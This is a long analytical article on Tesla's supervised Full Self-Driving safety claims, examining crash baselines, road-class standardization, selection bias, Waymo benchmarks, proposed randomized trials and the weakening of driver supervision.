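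That conclusion depends on how fast mileage grew. Owners drove 4.25 billion FSD miles in 2025, according to Teslarati (2026). If the whole fleet's miles were spread over the year as the Hardware 4 cars' miles were, about 2.8 billion of them fell in January to September. The running total rose from about 7.3 billion miles at the start of 2026 to 10 billion in early May, and five more months at the late-April pace of 29 million miles a day would add 4.3 billion. That would bring the total for January to September 2026 to about 7 billion miles, 2.5 times as many as in the same months of 2025.

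On these estimates, crashes per mile rose about 8%, though chance alone could move the figure by 12% either way. An increase in the share of city driving accounts for most of the rise. Motorhead reports that, according to Tesla, the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026. If FSD kept its 2025 collision rate on each type of road, that shift would raise the overall rate by 7%.

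In the federal figures, non-highway crashes grew in line with non-highway miles, which rose about 2.9-fold, so there is no sign that FSD got worse at city driving. Highway crashes grew 2.6-fold on about 2.3 times the miles, a 15% rise per mile that could be due to chance. Tesla's European file shows a similar increase, with a highway crash rate 17% higher in 2025 than in 2024, but this is also too small to distinguish from noise.

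This reassuring result is open to doubt because the crash count covers the US and includes Autopilot, while the mileage covers FSD worldwide. If Autopilot driving grew more slowly than FSD driving, or if much of FSD's growth was abroad, the relevant mileage grew by less than 2.5 times. If it had only doubled, crashes per mile would be up 35%.

The federal count may also be incomplete. It uses a wider window and includes Autopilot, so it should exceed Tesla's own count of FSD collisions. Yet Motorhead's percentages imply only 351 airbag crashes in nine months of 2025, compared with 536 for three-quarters of Tesla's twelve-month total of 715. Tesla's figure includes Canada and Mexico, as well as collisions that fired only a pretensioner, which may explain some of the gap. Koopman notes that NHTSA was already investigating whether Tesla reports crashes properly. If its reporting has since improved,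 the federal total would have risen even if the number of crashes had not.

Motorhead says that Tesla's own reports show a decline too. Some decline is expected, because the shift towards city driving would by itself lower the November figure of 5.1 million miles per major collision to about 4.8 million. A figure well below that would be evidence of a real deterioration, but it still wouldn't justify applying the headline's "less safe than humans" to supervised FSD (the robotaxis are a separate matter). On Tesla's February counts, the FSD collision rate would have to rise 2.4-fold to match that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

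Quarterly counts by road type, hardware and release would help greatly to settle the dispute. Tesla gave European regulators quarterly counts by road type for Hardware 4 cars, but those counts stop in October 2025.

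## Choosing a fair comparison with human drivers

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, promoted the idea of "a car on FSD being 10x safer". At a shareholder meeting that November, Musk used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. Both claims compare Tesla's cars with the average American vehicle. Even if Tesla counted every collision and mile correctly, the value of these ratios would still depend on whether that average is a fair baseline.

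### The sevenfold and tenfold claims

Reuters examined Tesla's claims in May 2026 and found that they compared two different kinds of crash. Tesla counted crashes in which airbags deployed for its own cars, but for everyone else it used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, and the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. Tesla had lowered its claim to sevenfold in November 2025, when it dropped Autopilot from its figures, but it kept the tow-away baseline.

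Tesla explains on its public safety page how it chose among three federal crash databases. One covers only fatal crashes, and another consists mostly of crashes too mild to set off airbags (about 72% of those in 2023 damaged only property). Tesla chose the third, the Crash Investigation Sampling System, because its crashes were closest in severity to Tesla's own major collisions. It samples crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. The choice is sensible, but Tesla could have used only the crashes in which airbags deployed, since, as Reuters points out, the database identifies them.

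By Tesla's description, the baseline also includes every vehicle in a tow-away crash, even those that weren't towed themselves. A Tesla counts only if its own restraints deploy. Waymo publishes both kinds of rate for human drivers in its cities. Per million miles, 1.61 vehicles are in a crash where any vehicle's airbag deploys, but only 1.06 have their own airbag deploy.

Tesla's other national comparisons have the same problem. No federal count matches its minor collisions, so Tesla multiplies its national estimate for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. It uses the same cars to split the national rate into highway and non-highway driving. The page's claims of seven times fewer major collisions, seven times fewer minor ones and five times fewer off the highway therefore all depend on one federal estimate.

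The other well-known objection concerns vehicle age. Koopman told Reuters that "any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car". Reuters gives the average age of a Tesla as 4.1 years, against 12.8 for all American vehicles, and most manufacturers added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring in the years separating the two.

The share of the advantage that comes from vehicle age is less clear. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with human drivers in the latest generation of vehicles, the reductions were 86% and 90%, which implies that the newest human-driven cars produce roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer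 injury claims than the average one. The effect looks bigger in Tesla's European file, where the oldest cars, which lack active safety features, had 1.18 major collisions per million miles, against 0.51 for manually driven cars with those features. But the old cars had only 189 collisions, and their owners may drive differently. By either estimate, vehicle age inflates Tesla's claim by less than the tow-away error does.

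If Benedetti's threefold correction also applies to the newer claim, the claimed factor of seven falls to about 2.3. Comparing FSD with other Teslas gives nearly the same ratio and requires no federal data. In Tesla's February 2026 figures, FSD goes 2.4 times as far between major collisions as manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid". Koopman, one of Tesla's most persistent critics, also argues that anyone asking whether FSD improves safety should compare Teslas with it on and off. Using the highway figures Tesla published in November 2025, Koopman gets 8.9 million miles with FSD on against 5 million with it off. That is an advantage of 1.8 times before accounting for any of the other objections, whereas Tesla advertises the sevenfold figure.

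### FSD against manually driven Teslas

Study 5 in Tesla's European file makes this comparison in the most detail. It covers North America from January to October 2025 and reports major collisions per million miles. The manually driven cars all have active safety features.

| Road class | FSD: collisions / million miles driven | FSD rate | Manual: collisions / million miles driven | Manual rate | Ratio |
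|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 / 1,206 | 0.118 | 2,430 / 11,409 | 0.213 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 29 / 201 | 0.144 | 1,153 / 2,511 | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 162 / 423 | 0.383 | 6,275 / 8,258 | 0.760 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 49 / 82 | 0.597 | 2,810 / 2,812 | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| All roads pooled | 382 / 1,912 | 0.200 | 12,668 / 24,990 | 0.507 | 0.39 |

The pooled ratio of 0.39 is lower than the ratio on three of the four road classes. FSD's overall rate is lowered by its larger share of highway miles, which are the safest for both groups. Local access roads, the most dangerous class, account for 4% of FSD miles and 11% of manual miles. Part of FSD's advantage in the pooled ratio therefore comes from the roads it was used on, not from how it drove.

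The standard remedy, called standardization, is to give both groups the same mix of roads. Take the miles that people drove manually on each class of road, and work out how many collisions FSD would have had over that distance at its own rate for that class:

| Road class | Manual miles (millions) | FSD collisions per million miles | Collisions expected at FSD's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 11,409 | 142 / 1,206 | 1,343 |
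| Arterial | 2,511 | 29 / 201.4 | 362 |
| Urban collector | 8,258 | 162 / 422.6 | 3,166 |
| Local access | 2,812 | 49 / 82.1 | 1,678 |
| Total | 24,990 | | 6,549 |

The manual drivers actually had 12,668 major collisions, so the standardized ratio is 6,549 / 12,668, or 0.52. FSD's advantage falls from 61% fewer major collisions to 48% fewer. The 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.58, and most of the uncertainty comes from the 49 FSD collisions on local roads and the 162 on urban collectors.

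The rates can also be weighted by FSD's mileage. At the manual rates, those miles would have produced about 752 major collisions instead of 382, a ratio of 0.51. The ratios for minor collisions are similar, at 0.39 pooled and 0.48 after standardization. A difference this large and consistent is not due to chance, but it is still unclear how much of it is due to FSD.

### What road class leaves out

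Four road classes describe driving only coarsely. Tesla lists traffic, weather, time of day and the complexity of the situation as factors its fleet studies don't control for. These factors matter because drivers can see all of them when deciding whether to switch FSD on.

An owner using FSD on an urban collector at dusk might take over for the last two miles because heavy rain has started and there are roadworks ahead. The dangerous miles then count as manual and the easy ones as FSD, even though the road class hasn't changed. If the car crashes a minute after the takeover, the collision also counts as manual. A careful driver should take over in these conditions. Koopman gives the example of sun glare, which reportedly makes FSD switch itself off and also makes driving harder for humans. Reuters cites research showing that motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic.

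FSD drove only about 7% of the miles in Study 5, which leaves plenty of room for such choices. Its share was nearly 10% on highways but under 3% on local access roads, so the FSD miles there could be quite unusual.

A simple calculation shows how strong the selection would have to be. Suppose some miles are hard, with a collision rate h times that of easy miles. Write p_F for the share of FSD miles that are hard and p_M for the share of manual miles. If FSD made no difference at all, the ratio would still come out as

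(1 + p_F(h − 1)) / (1 + p_M(h − 1))

If hard miles are four times as dangerous and make up 25% of manual driving but 10% of FSD driving, that difference alone would produce a ratio of 0.74. FSD's true ratio would then be about 0.52 / 0.74, or 0.70, which is a useful but much smaller improvement. To explain the whole advantage, hard miles would have to be about six times as dangerous and make up 30% of manual miles but only 5% of FSD miles. That seems extreme, though nothing in Tesla's data rules it out. Selection can also make FSD look worse. Koopman mentions anecdotes of drunk drivers relying on it, which would add dangerous miles to FSD's total.

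The drivers may also differ. People who pay for FSD may be older, richer and more careful than other Tesla owners, and live in places with better roads. Koopman divides Tesla's 6.4 billion FSD miles by the 2.9 million US vehicles equipped for FSD and gets only about 2,200 miles per vehicle over its lifetime. Since many owners never use FSD, a minority must be driving most of the FSD miles. The cars differ too, because the FSD group contains only Hardware 4 vehicles, while Tesla states no such limit for the manual group in Study 5.

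Tesla can build a better-matched comparison group, as it did for Study 3, on lane changes, where the manual drivers all had Hardware 4 cars and had opted in to FSD. If selection had made FSD look safer than it is, matching the owners should move the ratio of collision rates towards 1. But Tesla reports 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a ratio of 0.01.

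A 99% reduction in these collisions is hard to believe when FSD prevents about half of minor collisions overall. The study counts a lane change whenever the car crosses a line with its indicator on, which could include a driver swerving round a stopped vehicle. Tesla also doesn't say how it counts a collision that happens after the driver takes over halfway through FSD's lane change. The matched owners are an improvement, and Tesla should repeat Study 5 with them, measuring collisions per mile and using its usual five-second window.

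Koopman concludes that Tesla's public page establishes "nothing useful" about FSD's practical safety, and that a fair comparison might show FSD to be more dangerous. That conclusion is too strong for Study 5, which appeared later and separates four classes of road. Selection bias would have to be severe to reverse the study's ratio of 0.52. But a regulator can't tell from the study whether supervised FSD prevents half of major collisions or a fifth.

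### Comparison with European drivers

A European regulator needs a European baseline, and it is a harder one to beat. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have 40 to 45% fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than in North America on most classes of road. Tesla's file compares FSD in North America with these European drivers:

| Road class | FSD, North America | Manual, Europe | Ratio (95% interval) |
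|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.117 | 1.00 (0.83–1.21) |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.252 | 0.57 (0.39–0.84) |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.454 | 0.84 (0.72–1.00) |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.619 | 0.96 (0.72–1.29) |

Standardized to the European mix of roads, the overall ratio is 0.86, with an interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.97. Tesla overstates the results in its summary of the study. It reports that FSD did better on every class of road, but the highway figure is a tie. It also reports that six of the eight comparisons (four with these cars and four with older Teslas) are statistically significant, but only five have p-values below 0.05.

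How much FSD would reduce collisions in Europe depends on why Europeans crash less than Americans. If their roads are safer, FSD should also have a lower collision rate in Europe than in America. If the drivers are better, FSD has fewer human errors to prevent, and Europe could see little or no benefit on highways. Study 5 can't separate the two explanations because it includes no FSD collisions from Europe.

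Customers there have since begun to supply some data. After two months in the Netherlands, Tesla North (2026) reported 3.5 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving. Off the highway the advantage was only 1.6 times, on the basis of three FSD collisions. On September 1 Tesla claimed 4.1 times fewer across five countries, using data from April to August, according to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, gives the distances behind that claim:

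| | FSD: collisions / million km | Manual: collisions / million km | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 / 65.5 | 137 / 578.1 | 5.2 times |
| Other roads | 9 / 36.6 | 490 / 717.6 | 2.8 times |
| Pooled | 12 / 102.1 | 627 / 1,295.7 | 4.1 times |

Highways make up 64% of the FSD distance and 45% of the manual distance, so the headline has the same flaw as the pooled American figure. Using the manual mix of roads for both lowers the ratio from 4.1 to 3.1. The ratio is also uncertain, with a range of about 1.7 to 5.6, because there were only twelve collisions. The result is encouraging, but all the selection problems remain, and it isn't clear what Tesla counted. The manual rate is 0.78 collisions per million miles, which seems to match neither of the rates in the European file, 0.28 for major collisions and 1.17 for major and minor ones together.

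### Waymo's matched benchmarks

Waymo has no manually driven fleet to compare with, so it builds a baseline from public records of police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It then standardizes by neighbourhood instead of road class, weighting the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's own miles driven there.

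Human crash rates vary widely by location. On the mix of streets Waymo drives, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparison with a national average would therefore make a company look less safe than it is in San Francisco and safer than it is in Phoenix.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. The rates below are the number of vehicles in such crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

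| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The estimated reduction in serious crashes is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. So few crashes are consistent with a true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The estimate for injury crashes is more certain and has changed little as mileage has increased. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier study by Waymo's researchers, at 7.1 million miles, found a reduction of 80%.

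Waymo has to make some debatable choices. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit Waymo's cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

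Other differences are harder to remove. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the public traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo can't compare crash rates at the same time of day. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars, so it can support the claim that Waymo is safer than today's traffic, but not that it is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The insurance study found that excluding the old cars makes little difference. Analysts also object that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The results can't be applied to rural roads or snow.

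A driverless fleet still allows a much cleaner comparison than a supervised one. Waymo's software drives every mile of a passenger's trip, including awkward left turns and rainstorms, so no driver can hand it only the easy parts. The comparison also avoids differences between owners who use the software and those who don't, and it needs no five-second rule to decide who was driving. Some selection remains, since the company chooses the cities, streets and weather in which it operates. But those choices are visible on a map and a benchmark can largely match them, whereas nobody records why a Tesla owner switched FSD off.

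Outsiders can also recalculate Waymo's crash rates, because Waymo publishes its mileage by area and the federal report number of each crash it counts. Tesla's file gives only totals.

### Studies that would show cause and effect

Tesla could largely settle whether supervised FSD prevents collisions by running a randomized trial. It would give a random half of a group of owners without FSD free access for a year, then count every major collision in both halves, no matter who or what was driving. Random assignment would make the two halves similar in their drivers, roads and weather. Counting all miles would avoid bias from drivers choosing when to use FSD, because a collision would stay in the same half's total even if the driver had just switched FSD off.

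Such a trial is well within Tesla's means. Suppose the owners with access use FSD for 30% of their miles, and that it really does cut major collisions by 48% on those miles. Their overall rate would fall by 0.30 × 0.48, or 14%, from 0.507 to 0.434 per million miles. Write λ₀ for the rate without access and λ₁ for the rate with it. With the same error risks as Kalra and Paddock used (5% for a false pass and 20% for a false fail), each group needs

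n = (λ₀ + λ₁) · ( (1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁) )²

or about 1.1 billion miles. Tesla's public page puts its US fleet at over three million cars and 30 billion miles a year, roughly 10,000 miles per car. Each group would need about 110,000 cars. Including minor collisions, which are three times as common, would cut that to about 27,000 if FSD reduces them by a similar proportion.

Dividing the 14% fall by the 30% of miles would then recover the 48%, provided that access affects collisions only through the use of FSD. The result would still apply only to miles where owners choose to use FSD, with a human supervising.

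European countries approved FSD at different times, which creates a natural experiment. Alvarez gives the launch dates as April 10 for the Netherlands, May 20 for Lithuania, May 29 for Estonia, June 9 for Denmark and June 10 for Belgium. An analyst could measure the change in the collision rate of all Teslas in each country after FSD launched there, then subtract the change over the same weeks in countries where it had not yet launched. This would remove seasonal effects and constant differences between countries.

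FSD drove only about 7% of the distance in those five countries, so even if it prevented two-thirds of collisions on that distance, the total would fall by only about 5%. That drop would be hard to distinguish from chance, because the total of 639 collisions has a standard error of 4% by itself. The comparison would work better if it covered only the roughly 70,000 owners who took up FSD and counted all their driving before and after their country's launch. It should use the national launch date rather than each owner's subscription date, because an owner might subscribe when starting a long motorway commute, and the commute would also change the collision rate.

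Tesla could also test for selection with data it probably already has, by looking at collisions that FSD can hardly influence. If a car has been stopped at a red light for ten seconds and another car hits it from behind, the surrounding traffic caused the crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses a related technique called quasi-induced exposure, which measures a driver's exposure to risk by counting the crashes that driver didn't cause. If stationary Teslas suffer 30% fewer such hits per mile with FSD on than with a human driving, then FSD is being used on easier miles, and roughly that share of its advantage is unrelated to how it drives.

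## Allowing for the driver who supervises

A randomized trial would remove the bias that comes from owners choosing when to use FSD, but a person would still be behind the wheel for every FSD mile. That person prevents some of the collisions the network would otherwise have had, and crash counts don't include those.

### The case for judging car and driver together

Tesla argues in its European file that judging FSD (Supervised) only by how well it drives would be "a fundamental mischaracterization". The product consists of the network, a driver-monitoring system, limits on what the car will do, instruction for owners, and an attentive human who can take over.

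For supervised use, this is a good argument. A cyclist in Rotterdam has no reason to care whether the driver or the system braked. Researchers assess automatic emergency braking the same way, by comparing the crash rates of human-driven cars with and without it. Ten traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that Tesla is comparing human drivers with human drivers who have FSD. They are right, and this undermines Tesla's claims about the technology by itself, but a regulator deciding whether to allow supervised FSD needs that comparison.

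The argument does depend on supervision staying as good as it was, and it says nothing about the car without its driver.

### Two systems with the same record

Write h for the rate at which the system would crash if nobody acted, and m for the chance that the driver fails to prevent such a crash. The collision rate in the record is

λ = h × m

Suppose the record shows one collision per 5 million miles, which is close to Tesla's figure for major collisions. Very different systems could have produced it:

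| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes if nobody acts (h) | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per million miles |
| Chance the driver fails to prevent one (m) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 |
| Collisions in the record (h × m) | 1 per 5 million miles | 1 per 5 million miles |
| Increase in collisions without the driver | 500-fold | 5-fold |
| How often a driver covering 10,000 miles a year must prevent a crash, or fail to | Once a year | Once a century |

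A hundred billion more miles would give a very precise λ but leave h and m as uncertain as before. Since m can't exceed 1, the record does set a minimum for h, but that minimum doesn't hold if drivers cause some of the collisions themselves, as the driver in Katy may have done by flooring the accelerator.

Some near-misses that belong in h but are missing from the collision count were recorded on video. Former Tesla employees who labeled training clips told Reuters that they had seen drivers take over at the last second when FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks.

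The value of m also depends on how the system fails. A car that drifts slowly towards a barrier gives its driver several seconds to react, while one that swerves gives almost none. Suppose a system has 90 slow failures per million miles, of which drivers miss 1 in 1,000, and 0.2 sudden failures, of which they miss half. It has 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 collisions per million miles. An update that eliminates the slow failures cuts h by 99.8% but the collision rate by only about half, and m rises from roughly 1 in 475 to 1 in 2, although the drivers are as attentive as before. More worryingly, a release with twice as many slow failures would nearly double h but raise the collision rate by less than half.

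Bad conditions can raise h and m together. NHTSA is investigating crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions, and Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports nine of them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as the system failing to detect that its cameras' view is impaired and failing to warn the driver. A driver who relies on that warning is a poor backup when it doesn't come, and fog also makes the hazard harder for the driver to see.

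### Why supervision can weaken as the system improves

System A frightens its driver about once a year, which gives the driver a reason to keep watching and some practice at taking over. The driver of System B may never see a dangerous failure before the one they need to catch. The resulting loss of vigilance is usually called automation complacency.

If h falls tenfold and m rises tenfold, the collision rate doesn't change. If m rises by more than that, the collision rate goes up even though the network has improved. Because m can't go above 1, total complacency could make System B at most five times as dangerous, but it could make System A 500 times as dangerous. The risk is greatest for a system that works well enough for people to relax but still fails often enough that they need to intervene.

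It doesn't take many inattentive drivers to do the damage. Suppose attentive drivers of System A miss 1 failure in 500, but in 1% of miles the driver is asleep and misses all of them. The average m becomes

0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.012

which is six times as high, and five in six collisions happen in that 1% of miles. With System B, the same 1% raises collisions by only 4%.

Tesla could use this difference to estimate h. When nobody is watching, m is close to 1 and the collision rate is close to h. Tesla has already matched attention warnings to lane changes, so it could publish the collision rate for stretches in which the driver ignored repeated warnings. This estimate would probably be too low, because people tend to look away on easier roads, but a rate far above the fleet average would be strong evidence that the system resembles A more than B.

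### How drivers behave with Level 2 systems

Much of the field evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study of people using Volvo's Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from traffic. Drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The effect was larger than with adaptive cruise control alone, which fits the idea that drivers do less when more of the driving is automated.

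IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later ran two more month-long studies, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. In one, 29 volunteers were distracted for about 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist. Some multitasked more as they grew comfortable with the system, and others multitasked from the beginning.

In the other study, 14 people new to partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. They covered just over 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and many quickly learned when the warnings would come.

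At 65 mph a car travels about 87 metres in three seconds. That understates the problem, because noticing that the car has misread the road and deciding what to do about it is much harder than nudging the wheel after a reminder. Fortune (2022) reports that in NHTSA's review of 16 Autopilot crashes, mostly involving emergency vehicles, many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but took no action to avoid the crash. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact.

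These studies are small, and the systems are older and less capable than FSD. We also can't convert "distracted 30% of the time" into a value of m, because people may glance away mostly when the road is empty. But the changes over a month matter for Tesla's data, because FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2025 and many of the miles may come from people who were still new to it. In the European customer figures that Tesla published in September 2026, no customer could have used FSD on their own roads for more than five months. If vigilance keeps falling with use, both sets of figures overstate how well drivers will supervise in the longer term.

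### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

Steady assistance might make up for the lost attention. If so, cars with partial automation should crash less than similar cars without it.

The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, looked for this effect in insurance claims (summarised in IIHS, 2024). Nissan Rogues from 2017–19 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, but adding Nissan's ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. For 2013–17 BMWs and Minis, warning and braking cut those claims by 13%. Adding adaptive cruise control took the reduction to 25%, and BMW's partial automation brought no significant further reduction. The larger reduction with cruise control is itself hard to attribute to that feature, because the BMWs that had it also had a better emergency braking system.

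Claims data don't include the type of road, so a benefit on motorways could disappear among parking-lot scrapes. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports from 17 states to study the types of crash these systems might prevent, and estimated mileage from odometer readings. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist did have fewer crashes per mile than Rogues with only the corresponding crash-avoidance feature:

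| Crash type | Limited-access highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Lane departure | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

The right-hand column shows a larger benefit on slow streets than on highways, which ProPILOT Assist can't have produced. Below 37 mph, it keeps the car centred only when following another vehicle, and drivers rarely use it on slow streets. The cars or their owners must therefore have differed in some other way. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since the advantage in lane-departure crashes on highways grew to 43% in the dark. For the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant benefit.

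Cicchino concludes that there is "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes. That is fair for the cars studied, but it is weak evidence about FSD. Nobody knew when the drivers had the systems switched on. If they used one for a quarter of their highway miles and it prevented 20% of crashes on those miles, their total highway crashes would fall by only 5%, which would be easy to miss. FSD also does far more than keep a car in lane. The method does carry over, though. Tesla could check whether cars whose owners subscribe to FSD also crash less when FSD is off, which would reveal differences between owners that have nothing to do with the software.

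### Tesla's evidence on fatigue and attention

Tesla's file contains two studies that point the other way. Study 4 counts signs of fatigue detected by the driver-monitoring system on North American highways in 2025:

| | Highway miles | Fatigue events | Events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD | 1,575,803 | 701 | 0.44 |
| Manual, with active safety features | 2,053,356 | 2,744 | 1.34 |

The ratio is 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.36. People plausibly tire less when they aren't steering, but the sample covers only 0.13% of the FSD highway miles in Tesla's mileage study and 0.02% of the manual ones, and Tesla doesn't explain how it chose the sample. Tesla's calculation also treats each event as independent, so the interval is too narrow if one sleepy driver can set off several events on the same trip.

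A bigger uncertainty is whether the detector works equally well in both modes. If it catches a share s_F of fatigue events with FSD and s_M in manual driving, then

observed ratio = true ratio × s_F / s_M

Two equally tired groups would produce Tesla's result if the detector were only a third as sensitive with FSD on. That could happen if the detector relies partly on how the person drives. Tesla says its drowsiness feature uses the cabin camera and issues alerts when it identifies "fatigued driving patterns". If those patterns include wandering in the lane, a drowsy driver won't show that sign while FSD is steering. Tesla could settle this by having people rate random samples of cabin videos from both modes for drowsiness, without knowing which mode was active.

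Fatigue is also only one way to stop supervising. A driver reading messages on a phone is wide awake.

Study 3 looks at attention more broadly, using 513 million lane changes that FSD made for North American customers in late 2025. In the seven seconds before the lane change, the driver had received a monitoring warning in 2.5% of cases and a request to look at the road in 0.6%. Tesla calls this evidence of high attentiveness. But if warnings were equally common throughout a drive, 2.5% of seven-second windows would mean a warning about every four and a half minutes. There is no figure for manual driving to compare this with, and the absence of a warning shows only that the monitor detected no problem.

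The same study compares where drivers looked in the five seconds before crossing a lane line. With FSD, 92.4% made at least one relevant check before moving left, against 90.7% in manual driving. Before moving right, 91.8% did so with FSD, against 81.4% in manual driving. Tesla concludes that supervising improves awareness.

The drivers, however, were Tesla's own engineering operators in Europe, whose job is to watch the system. Their 28,307 lane changes are weak evidence of how an owner behaves on the 200th commute. Tesla says that demonstration drives with people who weren't trained safety drivers gave consistent results, but people are also likely to pay attention during a demonstration. Tesla also counts a glance at the car's screen as a safety check, along with glances at the mirrors and side windows. Someone using FSD has an extra reason to look at the screen, to see what the car is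 about to do, and the screen shows only what the car has detected. The comparison would be more informative if it excluded glances at the screen and used customers, grouped by how long they have used FSD.

### Driver monitoring and its limits

FSD monitors the driver with a cabin camera that tracks the eyes and head, and by measuring force on the steering wheel. If the driver seems inattentive, the warnings escalate to "Take Over Immediately". If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a controlled stop. FSD relies more on the camera in Europe, where Tesla's exemptions let the system omit requests to hold the wheel while the camera can see the driver.

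Outside tests of Tesla's safeguards have given mixed results. In 2024, IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems from nine makers, including Tesla, on how well they prevent misuse. Only one, from Lexus, reached "acceptable", and eleven were "poor", according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) reports that Autopilot scored 94% for backing the driver up in an emergency, which includes stopping safely when the driver is unresponsive, but only 30% for how it assists and informs the driver. The testers objected to the name Autopilot and to steering that resists the driver and then switches the assistance off.

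Tesla has already had to strengthen its driver monitoring once. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit a series of emergency vehicles. The investigation led to a recall in December 2023 that covered nearly all Teslas in the US, PBS News reported. Tesla updated its software to detect inattention better and alert the driver. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the update was sufficient, and Reuters reported in May 2026 that the inquiry was still active. If the update changed only the monitoring, it should have lowered m and left h unchanged, so comparing Autopilot's collision rate on each type of road before and after the update would show how much the stronger monitoring helps. Tesla has the collision and mileage data to make this comparison.

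In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transportation secretary to act on an NBC News report. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) says NBC found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that owners use sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves to fool the driver-monitoring camera. In an example of automation complacency, one owner who sleeps with FSD on told NBC that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away".

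Videos that people chose to post prove that drivers can get past the monitoring, but they can't show how common this is among more than a million subscribers. A short clip may also end before the car's warnings do. As the calculation for System A shows, even a very small share of drivers who get past the monitoring could account for most collisions.

Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that Teslas display to tired drivers: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* argues that the car should pull over instead. NHTSA had raised the same concern a year earlier, when Topka (2025), the head of its defects office, wrote to Tesla that the feature recommends FSD just when the driver may be unable to supervise it.

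Whether the message makes the road safer depends on h. Manually driven Teslas have 0.21 major collisions per million highway miles. Suppose drowsiness raises that tenfold, to about 2. If the driver switches on FSD and then falls asleep, the rate becomes h, which is 1 per million miles for System B and 100 for System A. The message would roughly halve the collision rate with System B and multiply it by nearly 50 with System A, and Tesla's collision record can't distinguish the two systems. Stopping for a rest is safer than driving drowsy or sleeping with FSD on.

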